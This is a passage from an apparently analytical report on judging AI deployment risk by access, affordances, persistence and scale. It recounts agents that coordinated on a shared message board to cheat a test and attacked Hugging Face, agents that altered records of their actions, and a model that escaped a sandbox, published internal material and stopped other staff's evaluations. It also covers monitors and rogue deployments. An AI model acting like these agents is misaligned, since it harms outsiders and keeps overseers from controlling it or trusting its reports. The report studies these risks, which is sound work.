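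The equality holds only if *q* stays the same and the runs are independent. Carrying state forward changes *q*. In a long run, an agent can build on failed attempts to get past a barrier, as OpenAI's long-running model did for an hour, while an agent restarted every 50 steps loses that progress. Restarting also discards useful lessons, so the long run is not always riskier. If the 200 short runs share a notes file, they gain much of the long run's advantage but can also pass mistakes to one another.

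Copies of a model may not be independent, because they share the same weights. If 200 copies read a misleading document, they may all misread it in the same way, which 200 employees probably would not. Copies that can communicate are not independent either, since one can pass a bad idea to the rest. The table compares extreme versions of these cases, with 200 runs that each have a 0.5% chance of going wrong on their own.

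| How the runs are related | Chance that any go wrong | How many go wrong if any do | Average number |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Independent** | 63% | Usually one or two | 1 |
| **All react identically to one document** | 0.5% | 200 | 1 |
| **All copy the first to go wrong** | 63% | 200 | 126 |

When copies make identical errors, failures are rarer but much larger, and an average doesn't show this. Communication between copies is worse in this example because the chance of a first failure stays high and the damage multiplies. In practice, communication can also help if one copy warns the others. Identical copies are also easier to fix, because a company can correct the same fault in all of them with one update.

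### Forecasting rare behaviour from small tests

Companies usually test a model on hundreds or thousands of queries and then let it answer billions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict which behaviours would appear at that larger scale. Because a single answer shows only whether the model misbehaved that time, they measured each query's elicitation probability, the chance that any one answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. A query that the model refuses 999 times in 1,000 looks safe in an ordinary test but has an elicitation probability of 0.1%.

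Most of the risk comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities, and Jones and colleagues found that these probabilities rise in a regular way as the number of queries grows. If *Q*(*n*) is the probability that only one query in *n* reaches, −log *Q*(*n*) falls roughly as a power of *n*. They fitted this relationship to the ten highest probabilities in a test set and extended it to larger numbers of queries. For example, if the worst query in 100 has a probability of 10^−8 and the worst in 1,000 has 10^−4, the exponent halves with each tenfold increase in queries, so the forecast is 10^−2 for 10,000 queries and 10^−1, or one in ten, for 100,000.

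They tried the method first on requests for instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 queries for each. Forecasts of the worst query's probability were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. They were too low, which is the dangerous kind of error, in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method. In a more realistic test, the researchers sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time.

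Jones and colleagues also gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet standing instructions for many jobs and asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. The forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned answer were off by 0.05 on average. This is weaker evidence about agents, because a model may act differently when it has tools than when it answers a questionnaire.

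The results support using such forecasts as an early warning, but not as proof of safety. The largest simulated deployments were at most a thousand times the size of the tests, a much smaller jump than from thousands of queries to billions. The researchers also assumed that queries in deployment would resemble those in the test, but real attackers adapt. The method also treats each query separately. If an agent's chance of misbehaving depends on what other agents have just told it, testing agents in isolation will not reveal that chance, however many the company tests.

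### The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face

The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents was a case of this kind. The most detailed account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI reading records of the incident.

In early July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which each agent has to use a particular flaw to break into a program and retrieve a piece of data called a flag. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another, but they all installed software from the same internal repository, which was not designed to keep its users' activity separate. Many of the tasks were impossible. The test's creators estimate that the specified flaw cannot be used in roughly 30% to 40% of the programs.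 Agents with such tasks began looking for ways to cheat, and some of them noticed traces of other agents in the repository.

On the evening of July 8, one agent started what became the main message board. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents had found it and sent over a thousand messages. By the end of July 13, about 1,200 agents had used it to send more than 70,000 messages and files. Greenblatt (2026) says in a summary that the agents had a universal cheat for the test within four hours.

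They didn't use it, because they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify anyone who had obtained the flag in the wrong way. OpenAI had not set up any such check. The agents had taken the idea from a paper about the test, and it spread through the board, so hundreds of them spent days trying to defeat the imagined check. About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of one model, which may help explain why so few questioned the belief, although the board would also have spread it among different models.

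The agents organised their work. One became the coordinator and sent roughly 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active, and the agents that received them often delegated parts to others. The group developed conventions for claiming and vetoing work. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own task but would give the group information. "Recruiters" looked for agents with little of their budget left and pressed them to volunteer. A lone agent would have had no reason to run these experiments, because once its own task was ruined it would have had nothing to gain from the answer.

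The attack grew out of this project. The agents hoped to find clues in Hugging Face's systems about how the scorer worked, and METR judges that this mattered more to them than stealing answers. On July 11, after one agent had found a way in and another had confirmed it, hundreds dropped their other work to join. About 700 took part, including over 90% of the 533 agents that had already been on the board for at least four hours. In their reasoning, they recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but thought it would help their peers.

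Early on July 12, a large share of the runs ended at the same moment, including those of every central coordinator of the attack that METR had identified, and activity fell sharply. METR does not know why the runs ended. Hugging Face cut off the remaining agents on July 13. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), Hugging Face had recorded the intrusion without knowing whose model was responsible, and it later reconstructed more than 17,000 events.

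According to OpenAI's technical report, agents had already used the repository to communicate in May and compromised it in early July, causing an outage. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several such warning signs.

The number of agents was only one cause. The impossible tasks gave the agents a reason to cheat, the shared repository gave them a way to communicate, and OpenAI had deliberately reduced the safeguards for the test. A smaller batch might have found the same channel, since other agents had started a different board about five hours before the main one. The larger number clearly added labour and made individual agents expendable. But the agents never found a general way to fool the scorer during the period METR studied, and METR cannot tell how much their coordination helped or distracted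 them.

The 1,200 agents on the board were at most about 6% of those OpenAI launched, so an average over the whole test would have made the problem look small. Yet nearly every agent on the board when the attack began joined in. The scale entry should therefore list every channel that copies share, including software repositories, caches and storage that nobody intended for communication.

METR's account has gaps because OpenAI chose the dates and questions in scope and could remove non-public information. METR says that, except where its report notes otherwise, nothing important to its conclusions is missing. In the comments on a copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, one reader criticised OpenAI for taking credit for an independent investigation while imposing such restrictive terms. The criticism is fair on the wider questions, since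 the investigators could not examine whether the behaviour was part of a pattern or whether OpenAI's remedies would work. It is a weaker objection to the main findings, because METR had the messages themselves and about 1,300 transcripts.

### Human review and scale before release

The investigation also shows how quickly agents running at scale can produce more text than people can review. About 63,000 of the items on the board were individual messages. At ten seconds each, one person would need 22 working days to read them, and most of the transcripts were far longer, often many millions of tokens. The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. METR found that these agents made errors that went unnoticed for some time, and often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading.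 GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models in the attack. METR saw no sign that it lied, but could not rule it out.

In about 7% of the transcripts METR examined, agents had made the record show a different action from the one they took. All the cases METR found were small experiments, though it acknowledges that more careful tampering would have been harder to detect. More reviewers would not solve this, because they would read the same altered records.

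Agents can run at large scale without a release. OpenAI says that the incident was driven mainly by a research model that it used only internally, and METR adds that the company did not intend the model for production. Anthropic's September 2026 figure of roughly 30,000 agents running at once also describes internal use. The two companies' numbers are not directly comparable, because OpenAI's tens of thousands counts agents launched, while Anthropic's figure counts agents running at one moment. A large number of agents also doesn't mean that they were misbehaving or in contact with one another.

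The number of copies limits how closely people can watch them. Checking each of 30,000 agents for one minute every hour would take 500 people reading at all times. A company will more likely depend on automated monitors. The profile should list these separately from human reviewers and name the model each one runs on, because a monitor that is another copy of the model it watches may make the same mistakes.

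## Judging which dimensions carry which risks

Even with a complete profile of a deployment, an evaluator still has to work out which facts matter for which risk. Cutting the number of users from a million to fifty greatly reduces the risk from criminals but has almost no effect on the risk that an agent will misuse a password. A short test, applied to one threat at a time, helps the evaluator identify which dimensions matter for it.

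### The lowest-value test

The evaluator first describes the threat in enough detail that people would recognise it if it happened, for example "a customer uses the model to write ransomware" rather than "the model is dangerous". The evaluator then sets one dimension of the profile to its lowest value, leaves the others as they are, and asks whether this eliminates the threat, reduces it or leaves it unchanged. The evaluator restores that dimension and repeats the question for the next one.

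"Lowest" here means the lowest value at which somebody can still use the system. For access, that is a handful of vetted employees who can only send queries. For affordances, it is text on a screen, with no tools. For persistence, it is one short session that leaves nothing behind, and for scale, it is one copy at a time. Permissions decrease along with affordances.

Affordances matter most, and access least, when the threat is that an agent breaks into another company's computers without authorisation. With access at its lowest, only five employees can use the agent, but it can still attack, as OpenAI's agents did during an internal test in July 2026. With affordances at their lowest, the agent would have to persuade one of the five to carry out the attack, which greatly reduces the threat. Limiting the agent to one short session gives it less time to get past a barrier, and limiting it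 to one copy leaves it without helpers, but a single agent could still attack quickly.

A threat can survive each of the four changes made separately and still depend on the profile, because two dimensions may offer different routes to the same harm. For example, an assistant could leak medical records by sending them over a network connection or by showing them to an outside user, and removing one route leaves the other open. If a threat survives all four separate changes, the evaluator should therefore change the dimensions two at a time, which adds six questions.

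The table applies the test to six threats. Its entries are judgements about typical systems, and an evaluator working from a particular profile may judge differently.

| Threat | Access: a few vetted staff | Affordances: text only | Persistence: one short session | Scale: one copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Misuse by outsiders** | Ends, barring theft or a leak | Shrinks; answers can still help an attacker | Shrinks; the attacker can keep notes | Shrinks; few attackers get a turn |
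| **Misuse by insiders** | Shrinks; a few insiders remain | Shrinks; answers can still help | Shrinks; the insider can keep notes | Shrinks; nobody can run a secret workforce |
| **Theft of weights** | Shrinks; fewer accounts to steal | Shrinks a little; closes routes through the system | Survives | Survives |
| **Unauthorised action by the system** | Survives | Shrinks a lot; a person has to act | Shrinks | Shrinks |
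| **Sabotage of AI research** | Survives | Shrinks; flawed suggestions remain | Shrinks; less chance to build on earlier work | Shrinks; one copy affects less code |
| **Correlated failure across many users** | Ends | Shrinks; bad advice remains | Survives | Ends; one copy serves few people |

Only changes in access or scale eliminate a threat completely, and they do so only for the two threats that require many people. One of these is correlated failure, in which the same fault affects many people at once. It can happen even if the system has no tools and runs only briefly. After a faulty update, a chatbot could give millions of people the same wrong dosage for a medicine in one morning.

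The risk of someone stealing the model's weights hardly depends on the deployment profile. A thief can copy the weights from a disk even if nobody is running the model. A company therefore needs a separate account of how it secures them.

Sabotage is the hardest risk in the table to tie to one dimension because no single change to the deployment profile removes it. A model that can only suggest code may still introduce a subtle flaw into training software if a researcher pastes the suggestion in. Taking the system off AI research would remove the threat, but that changes the stakes of the task, which are separate from the profile, so it is worth running the same test on the stakes.

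### A chat model and a research agent

Two invented systems show how the test works on whole profiles. The first is a chat model with a billion users, no tools and no memory between conversations. The second is an agent that 200 researchers at an AI company use to run experiments. It has credentials for the company's computing cluster, works for days at a time and keeps notes.

The probabilities below are invented too. Each is the chance that a threat causes at least one serious incident in a year.

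| Threat | Chat model | Research agent |
|---|---|---|
| **Misuse by outsiders** | 20% | 0.1% |
| **Misuse by insiders** | 0.1% | 1% |
| **Theft of weights** | 1% | 2% |
| **Unauthorised action by the system** | 0.1% | 10% |
| **Sabotage of AI research** | 0.1% | 3% |
| **Correlated failure across many users** | 5% | 0% |
| **Average number of these threats that occur in a year** | 0.263 | 0.161 |

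The last row is the sum of each column, which is valid even if the threats are linked. On these guesses the chat model is riskier, but if the chance that outsiders misuse it is 10% instead of 20%, its total falls to 0.163 and the two systems are practically level. The totals also treat every incident as equally bad. If sabotage does more than about 4.5 times as much damage as the other incidents, perhaps because the flaws carry over into later models, the research agent is riskier even on the original guesses. Nobody can estimate these numbers to within a factor of two, so we can't tell from them which system is riskier.

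The guesses are much better at showing where each system's risk comes from. The two threats that need many people make up 95% of the chat model's total and less than 1% of the agent's. If the guesses for those two threats are both ten times too high for the chat model, the two still make up about two thirds of its total. If the guesses for the other four threats are all ten times too high for the agent, those four still make up 94% of its total.

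The choice of remedy is also robust to errors in the estimates. If the company cuts the agent's users from 200 to 20, and this reduces both kinds of misuse by 90%, the agent's total falls from 0.161 to 0.151. If it instead removes the cluster credentials, and this reduces unauthorised action to 0.5% and sabotage and theft to 1% each, the total falls to 0.036. Misuse by insiders would have to be nearly 14 times as likely as estimated in the table for cutting users to reduce the total as much as removing the credentials. The chat model has no credentials to remove, so its developer has to limit who can use it and what strangers can obtain from it.

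### Narayanan and Kapoor's argument from gradual adoption

The research agent poses risks even without customers, and people disagree about how seriously to take such risks. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI's benefits and risks come mainly from deployment, and that deployment is slow. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did, which would give people and institutions time to adapt.

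Narayanan and Kapoor separate four steps. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns those methods into products. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use a product, and diffusion is its spread through society. A breakthrough can speed up invention but not the other steps. They cite a survey in which 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, although it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. They also note that electricity brought few productivity gains for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station, because factory owners first had to redesign their factories around it.

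They expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes do the most harm. One of their examples is a tool from the health software company Epic for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in Epic's internal validation, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so during validation it was partly using the doctor's diagnosis to predict the disease. Experiences like this make hospitals cautious about adopting new tools.

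Narayanan and Kapoor apply the same reasoning to misalignment. Organisations give a system important work only after it has done less important work reliably. If someone told a robot to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible and it broke traffic laws, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before they put it in charge of a factory. They consider catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative of the risks they cover, and they treat deception by AI systems as an engineering problem that developers can work on during development and use.

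They expect access and scale to grow slowly, and affordances to expand after systems show good behaviour. The survey figures now support this only weakly, because they describe the use of much less capable systems in 2024. The argument about hospitals and factories is stronger because it depends on how organisations change, which a better model doesn't affect much.

Their later work narrows the claim. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they acknowledge that AI companions and "AI psychosis", one of the harms they link to flattering chatbots, took most observers by surprise. So slow adoption gives people time to respond to a harm, but they may still not know which harm to expect. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), a reply to the writer Derek Thompson, they say the argument from slow diffusion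 is about jobs. Their view of misuse depends instead on whether a new ability helps attackers or defenders more, because an attacker can do harm without waiting for an organisation to change how it works.

This is a concession, or at least a clarification that many readers of the first essay needed. Slow adoption therefore gives little protection against misuse by outsiders, which has the largest number in the chat model's column. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather meet that threat with resilience than with limits on what companies may release. Their examples include better security for hospitals and power grids and stricter screening of synthetic biology orders.

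AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes six of the original essay's theses, including the claims that advanced AI will be slow to diffuse and that control is enough without alignment. Control here means restricting and watching a system so that it can't do serious harm, whatever its aims.

### METR's argument about danger before release

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues that a powerful model can endanger the public even while its developer only stores it or uses it internally. The paper compares AI with ordinary products such as cars. A carmaker crash-tests a car before selling it because the main danger is to the people who will drive it. Testing before release suits AI in the same way if most of the risk comes from malicious customers or mass adoption.

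METR gives three ways this could happen. Someone could steal the weights, employees could secretly misuse the model, or the model could pursue unintended goals. In the last case, an agent might sabotage AI research, copy its weights to outside hardware, or persuade or coerce people into supporting it. METR adds that such risks could arise even during training. A test just before release can't prevent harm that has already happened inside the company.

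METR still thinks testing before release is likely necessary, since it can prevent harms such as customers using a model for cybercrime. It objects to treating an unreleased model as safe. It also notes that taking a model off a public API ends misuse through that API, and stopping internal use ends the risks from that use, but stopping training does not remove the risk of theft, because the company still has the weights.

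METR's argument, published in January 2025, was mostly about what could happen. The attack on Hugging Face, which involved a research model that OpenAI used only internally, is much stronger evidence for one part of that argument because it shows that a model can harm outsiders before release. It doesn't show that unreleased models will sabotage research or escape with their own weights.

### The threats on which they disagree

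Some of the disagreement is about what "deployment" means. METR's 2025 essay uses the word mostly for release to the public, while Narayanan and Kapoor use it for putting AI to work. An agent with cluster credentials is already deployed in the second sense, so Narayanan and Kapoor can accept that it might do harm before public release and still say that harm comes from deployment.

Both sides accept that misuse by outsiders is a real danger, but they disagree about where defences do most good. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a model often can't tell whether a persuasive email is for marketing or for phishing (tricking people into revealing passwords), so the main defences should be in email filters, browsers and staff training. METR's support for testing before release is compatible with all of these defences. The two sides don't clash on correlated failure either. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves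 raise the case of an agent that controls almost every consumer device and destroys data on a vast scale, and take it as a reason to avoid concentrating so much power in one company.

Narayanan and Kapoor seem to disagree with METR about misuse by insiders mostly because their original essay doesn't discuss it. METR worries that a few employees could secretly decide how to use a very powerful system. Narayanan and Kapoor also worry about concentrated power, but the remedy they stress is spreading AI more widely, which would do little to stop an employee of a leading company from misusing its newest model.

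Narayanan and Kapoor seem to disagree with METR about theft. They estimate that openly available models are at most a few months behind the best closed ones, and that rivals, especially governments, can catch up within months. If so, stolen weights give the thief only a short lead. METR considers theft serious enough that companies should secure their weights before developing stronger models. METR has the stronger argument for models with dangerous abilities, because an attacker may need only a few weeks to do harm.

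The main disagreement is over unauthorised action and sabotage inside AI companies. The argument from gradual adoption is weakest there, because a company can use its own model as soon as the model is ready, without a sales process or an outside regulator. The company's staff also decide how much to trust the model. As Narayanan and Kapoor would expect, Anthropic's staff gave Claude Mythos Preview more freedom because it was reliable, but its rare failures were sometimes reckless.

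Market pressure to be careful is also weaker when AI is used inside a company. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of self-driving cars. Waymo was cautious and succeeded commercially, while Cruise fell behind partly because it lost a licence. But the authorities could see what Cruise's cars did on the street, whereas an internal agent's mistakes may stay in a log that only its developer can read.

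Narayanan and Kapoor moved closer to METR after the 2026 incidents. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* (2026), they agree with security specialists that OpenAI had not protected itself adequately, and say that known control methods would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. They also say that controlling agents remains an unsolved problem, and that keeping up as agents become more capable will take investment. They want companies to be liable for what their agents do, and propose standards for how AI companies govern themselves.

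The remaining disagreement is about whether control can keep pace. Narayanan and Kapoor are cautiously optimistic, while AI Futures Project considers control without alignment insufficient. The attack can't settle this. If known methods would have stopped it, it is evidence that OpenAI failed to use them, but weaker evidence about an agent that could defeat them. Gradual adoption is still a good reason to expect that hospitals and factories will have some time to adapt, but not that an AI company using its own newest model will.

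### METR's assessment of internal agents

METR tried to measure this internal risk in its *Frontier Risk Report*, a pilot covering February 16 to March 16, 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes before it answers). The companies also shared non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and the pace of progress. METR wrote a private report for each company, agreed with the company on which non-public facts it could publish, and then wrote the public report.

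The exercise assessed each company, regardless of what it had released. METR designed it to be repeated regularly so that it would not depend on release dates. This suits the research agent in the comparison above, which might never be released.

METR's question was whether internal agents could start a rogue deployment and keep it going. It organised the evidence as a detective might:

- **Means** are the harmful actions agents are able to take. They correspond to a system's capability together with its affordances.
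- **Motive** is whether agents might attempt such actions. It corresponds to propensity.
- **Opportunity** is whether an attempt could succeed despite the company's safeguards. It depends mostly on oversight and on the permissions that software enforces.

An agent will copy itself to another server only if it has the skill, the inclination and a way to do it, so a company can reduce the risk by removing any one of them.

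On means, METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that agents could complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, if progress was easy to check. In the MirrorCode test, for example, agents recreated complex programs in a different programming language without seeing the original code. They were significantly weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an opponent's moves, all of which are needed to hide an operation from a company's security team.

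For evidence of agents' motives, METR drew on public reports, incidents that companies had privately disclosed to it, and cheating in its own tests. It rated each incident by how far the agent had knowingly exceeded its task and by what it had done to avoid detection. On hard tasks, agents routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish, or to appear to have finished. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken egregious action to gain long-term power. This suggests that agents' usual motive in early 2026 was to complete the task, but an agent with that motive can still do a lot of damage if the task is hard enough.

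METR concluded that agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but lacked the means to make them highly robust. According to the *Progress Report*, the agents could not have hidden a deployment of significant scale from an active investigation by the company, or kept one running against a high-priority effort to shut it down. The limits METR found are therefore on persistence and scale, and they depend on the company noticing that something is wrong and trying to stop it.

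The company's profile can't supply these limits, because a rogue deployment has a separate profile that nobody has approved. A company may allow an agent one copy and an eight-hour run, but if the agent starts a hidden copy elsewhere, neither limit applies to that copy.

The arrangements behind the pilot weaken it as a check on the companies. Any participant could leave silently before approving the use of its non-public information, so readers can't know whether a fifth company took part and withdrew. Participants could also remove or anonymise non-public information about themselves. METR says that no redacted information was important to its conclusions except where the report notes otherwise, but METR itself judged what was important and calls that judgement subjective. It admits setting a relatively high bar for challenging redactions. It also sometimes left out an unflattering claim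 that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, because its work depends on good relations with the companies.

On the other hand, the companies had no right to approve the public report. They received a draft a week before publication, and METR made only minor edits in response. METR therefore had more independence than in some of its earlier work, and it seems to have used some of it, since it called rogue deployments plausible at all four companies. The report is more trustworthy on that broad conclusion than on how often incidents occurred or how the companies compare, because METR deliberately avoided inviting comparisons between them.

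The reassuring half of the conclusion is also likely to be short-lived. METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust in the months after the assessment, and tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026. A company that cites the finding for a newer model should show that the model is still poor at stealth and strategy.

### Whether capability carries the risk

One objection to the whole approach is that the risk comes from a model's capability, and the dimensions only limit that risk. A model that can barely write a sentence is harmless however many tools it has. Shevlane and colleagues warn that a very capable and poorly aligned model, by contrast, could be dangerous even under tight restrictions. On this view, someone who fills in a profile is measuring the limits on the risk but not its source.

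Applying the lowest-value test to capability ends most of the six threats, because the model is then useless to criminals, not worth stealing and unable to sabotage anything on purpose. Correlated failure remains. Epic's tool did harm because it worked poorly, and a poor model with a billion users can give them all the same wrong answer. Capability also doesn't help much in choosing between remedies, since the chat model and the research agent could run on the same weights and still need quite different precautions.

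An experiment that kept the models the same and changed their circumstances gives some support for this reply. In *AURA-Eval*, Shang, Androna and colleagues (2026) took 157 records of agents using tools, stopped each one at a point where safety was at stake, and asked 20 models to write the next thought and action. They then changed one feature of the situation at a time. In one example, a user asks an agent to shut down a computer at midnight. The computer is running video-editing software in the original version and an intensive care monitor in the altered one.

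When the researchers removed a check that came before the action took effect, 52.3% of previously safe cases became unsafe. Changes in the number of people or things an action affected, which Shang and colleagues call "scale", also produced particularly high rates of unsafe actions. In the cases behind the 52.3% figure, a model may have done exactly the same thing in both versions, with nobody to stop it in the second. This weakens the figure as evidence that models behave worse when nobody is checking, but it matters less here because the objection is about where risk comes from, and identical behaviour can be safe in one deployment and harmful in another.

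The models also differed widely. When there was no safe way to do what the user asked, the frontier models acted unsafely in 27% to 40% of cases and the general open-weight models in 58% to 83%. When there was a safe way, the rates were 5% to 7% and 12% to 22%, respectively. The frontier models more often proposed an alternative, while the open-weight models more often carried out the request. The choice of model therefore matters a great deal, but in this experiment the models generally considered more capable were the safer ones. Shang and colleagues used situations without an attacker, and the models only wrote what they would do next, so the results are weak evidence of how a system trying to deceive its operators would behave.

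The objection is strongest for that kind of system. The lowest-value test assumes that a dimension stays where the company sets it, but a sufficiently capable system might change it. For such a system, an evaluator may have to change an entry in the threat table from "shrinks a lot" to "survives". METR's finding suggests that in early 2026 a company that was actively looking for a rogue deployment could still shut it down, so limits on persistence and scale were of some use. The evaluator should record which model the test assumed and repeat the test for each more capable model, starting with the entries that depend on the system being unable to change its own limits.

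## Testing whether a release changes the risk

An evaluator who knows which dimensions matter for a threat can judge a release by how it changes them. The evaluator writes one deployment profile for the day before the release and another for the day after, then marks each line as increased, decreased, unchanged or unknown. The evaluator then reassesses the threats that depend on a line that changed.

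Lines with no available information should be marked "unknown". For example, if a company hasn't disclosed how many copies its staff run, writing "unchanged" would be a guess, because the number may have doubled on the day of the release. Staff and customers need separate lines, because a release can give customers one system while employees keep using another.

### Claude Mythos Preview on April 6 and April 8, 2026

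Anthropic gave its staff Claude Mythos Preview on February 24 and announced it for selected partners on April 7. Most of what outsiders know about the internal use comes from two Anthropic documents dated April 7, the *System Card* (2026) and the *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which assesses the danger from the model's misaligned actions. Neither mentions a change to internal use on that date, so the staff entries below are the same for both dates.

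Before April 7, Anthropic had already shared early versions of the model with some external pilot users, and testers including METR, Epoch AI and government organisations had examined it. Anthropic's announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), says many partners had been using the model "for several weeks". If release means making a model available to anyone outside the company, this model's release began before April 7, on a date Anthropic has not disclosed. Comparing April 6 with April 8 therefore tests the effect of the announcement and of whatever access Anthropic added with it.

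| Entry | April 6 | April 8 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Access: staff** | Wide internal use; number of people unknown | The same | None disclosed |
| **Access: outsiders** | Pilot users, testers and many partners; number unknown | 11 named partners and over 40 other organisations; number of people unknown | Probably up; amount unknown |
| **Affordances: staff's system** | Coding tools, computing resources, some sensitive internal access; full list unknown | The same | None disclosed |
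| **Affordances: partners' system** | Unknown | The partners' own code and whatever else they connect; details unknown | Unknown |
| **Permissions: staff's system** | May work as an autonomous agent; may not manage access controls; other limits unknown | The same | None disclosed |
| **Permissions: partners' system** | Unknown | Cybersecurity work only | Unknown |
| **Persistence: staff's system** | Tasks of hours or days; longest run and stored memory unknown | The same | None disclosed |
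| **Persistence: partners' system** | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| **Scale: staff's system** | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| **Scale: partners' system** | Unknown | Unknown; up to $100 million in credits | Probably up; amount unknown |

The access line for outsiders is the best documented, but it lacks the number of people with access, which matters most for misuse. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026), organisations on an initial list could use the model through Amazon's cloud service in one US region, and Amazon would contact them. If 50 organisations had 20 users each, 1,000 people would have access. If they had 200 each, 10,000 people would. Using the earlier assumption that each user has a one-in-100,000 chance of being dangerous, the chance of at least one dangerous user is 1% with 1,000 people and 9.5% with 10,000.

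The credits allow a rough estimate of scale. After the research preview, partners were to pay $125 per million output tokens, so $100 million in credits would buy at most 800 billion output tokens, enough to keep about 500 copies writing at 50 tokens per second for a year. Partners could also buy more tokens. The only hint about the scale of internal use is Anthropic's report that its monitoring found clear cover-ups by early versions in fewer than one in a million transcripts from Claude Code, its coding tool. This suggests that there were more than a million transcripts.

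On these entries, the announcement mainly affected the risks of misuse by outsiders and unauthorised action on partners' systems. Anthropic limited misuse by vetting partners and restricting how they could use the model. It also used filters to detect cyber misuse, but not to block partners' requests. To limit unauthorised action, it urged partners not to use the model where a reckless action could cause harm that is hard to reverse.

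The danger of sabotaged AI research, by contrast, was the same on both days as far as outsiders can tell. Anthropic's assessment is consistent with this. Anthropic considered six ways in which misaligned actions by the model could lead to serious harm, all through use inside the company. It left out routes through external use because the model was not generally available. It also said that the model had the opportunity to take most of these actions, so limited affordances could not rule out any of the six. Anthropic judged the overall risk very low but higher than for earlier models. Readers can't fully check that judgement, because parts of the document are redacted.

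### The larger change on February 24

The same test gives a much larger result for February 24. Until then the model had worked mostly in training and test environments, but afterwards staff could use it as a coding agent on Anthropic's own systems for research, model training and security. Its affordances, permissions and probably its running time increased at once, without any release.

Anthropic seems to have recognised this, because it held the model back from such tools for 24 hours, which it had not done with earlier models. A small group ran about a dozen quick assessments in parallel, including replaying a week of real coding requests and having security specialists try to get the model to steal its own weights. The model refused, and the group found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals and recommended going ahead.

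A few dozen significant incidents followed during internal use. When a researcher asked the model to stop one evaluation, it shut down all similar evaluations, including those of other staff, despite warnings to be careful. In another case, it published internal technical material on GitHub against the user's wishes. In a test, a simulated user told it to escape from a sandbox and send a message to the researcher. It did so, then posted details of its method on several obscure but public websites without being asked. Some of these effects reached the public internet while the model was still internal.

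Nearly all the incidents involved earlier versions, and Anthropic says the final version is greatly improved. This matters for judging the model that partners received, but less for deciding when to worry, because the versions with the worst behaviour were in use before the announcement.

A profile based on what a company intends can also be wrong the day after a release. *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (Arab News, 2026) relays a report that a handful of people in a private online forum gained access to the model on the day it was announced. Fortune (2026) adds that one of them worked for a contractor of Anthropic's, and that the group used leaked information about the company's past practices to guess the model's location. The group reportedly used the model regularly, but not for cyberattacks. Anthropic said it was investigating a claim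 of access through a supplier's environment. The announcement may have prompted the attempt, but the group reportedly got in through a contractor, whom a list of staff and partners would not have included.

### GPT-4, the 5.1 models and an unreleased mathematician

GPT-4 is the older example of long internal use. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, report that it was used internally and safety-tested for roughly six months before its public launch in 2023. The launch opened GPT-4 to many more people, but some members of the public were already using it. Microsoft confirmed the same day that its new Bing search engine, in public preview since February, had been running on an early version of the model. An outsider's profile of GPT-4 written the day before would have missed those users. One of the model's best-known effects,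 the deceptive messages to a TaskRabbit worker, also occurred before the launch, during testing.

A shorter period of internal use does not mean that internal use has become less important. Delaney and colleagues contrast GPT-4's six months with three weeks of outside testing for GPT-5, but they note that the three weeks cover only METR's access, so GPT-5's internal period may have been longer. Duration is also a poor measure of exposure. An agent that works on a company's infrastructure for a day at a time could do more damage in six weeks than a chat model under test could do in six months.

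Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 show why the test needs a separate profile for each group of users. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the next pair share one underlying model, as Fable 5 and Mythos 5 did, so the 5.1 pair presumably do too. The public gets Fable, which has extra safeguards, and vetted organisations get Mythos. There is therefore no useful yes-or-no answer to whether Anthropic has released the model, because the public can use its abilities only as far as Fable's safeguards allow.

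For ordinary work, the public model, Fable 5.2, can come close to matching Mythos 5.2. On a test of scientific research, Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos scored 75.3%, and Anthropic attributes such gaps to tasks in which Fable's safeguards intervened. Anthropic lists only Mythos's scores on its cybersecurity tests, so readers can't see how much ability the safeguards remove in the area where it matters most. If somebody found a reliable way around the safeguards, the public would have access to abilities closer to those of Mythos without Anthropic releasing anything.

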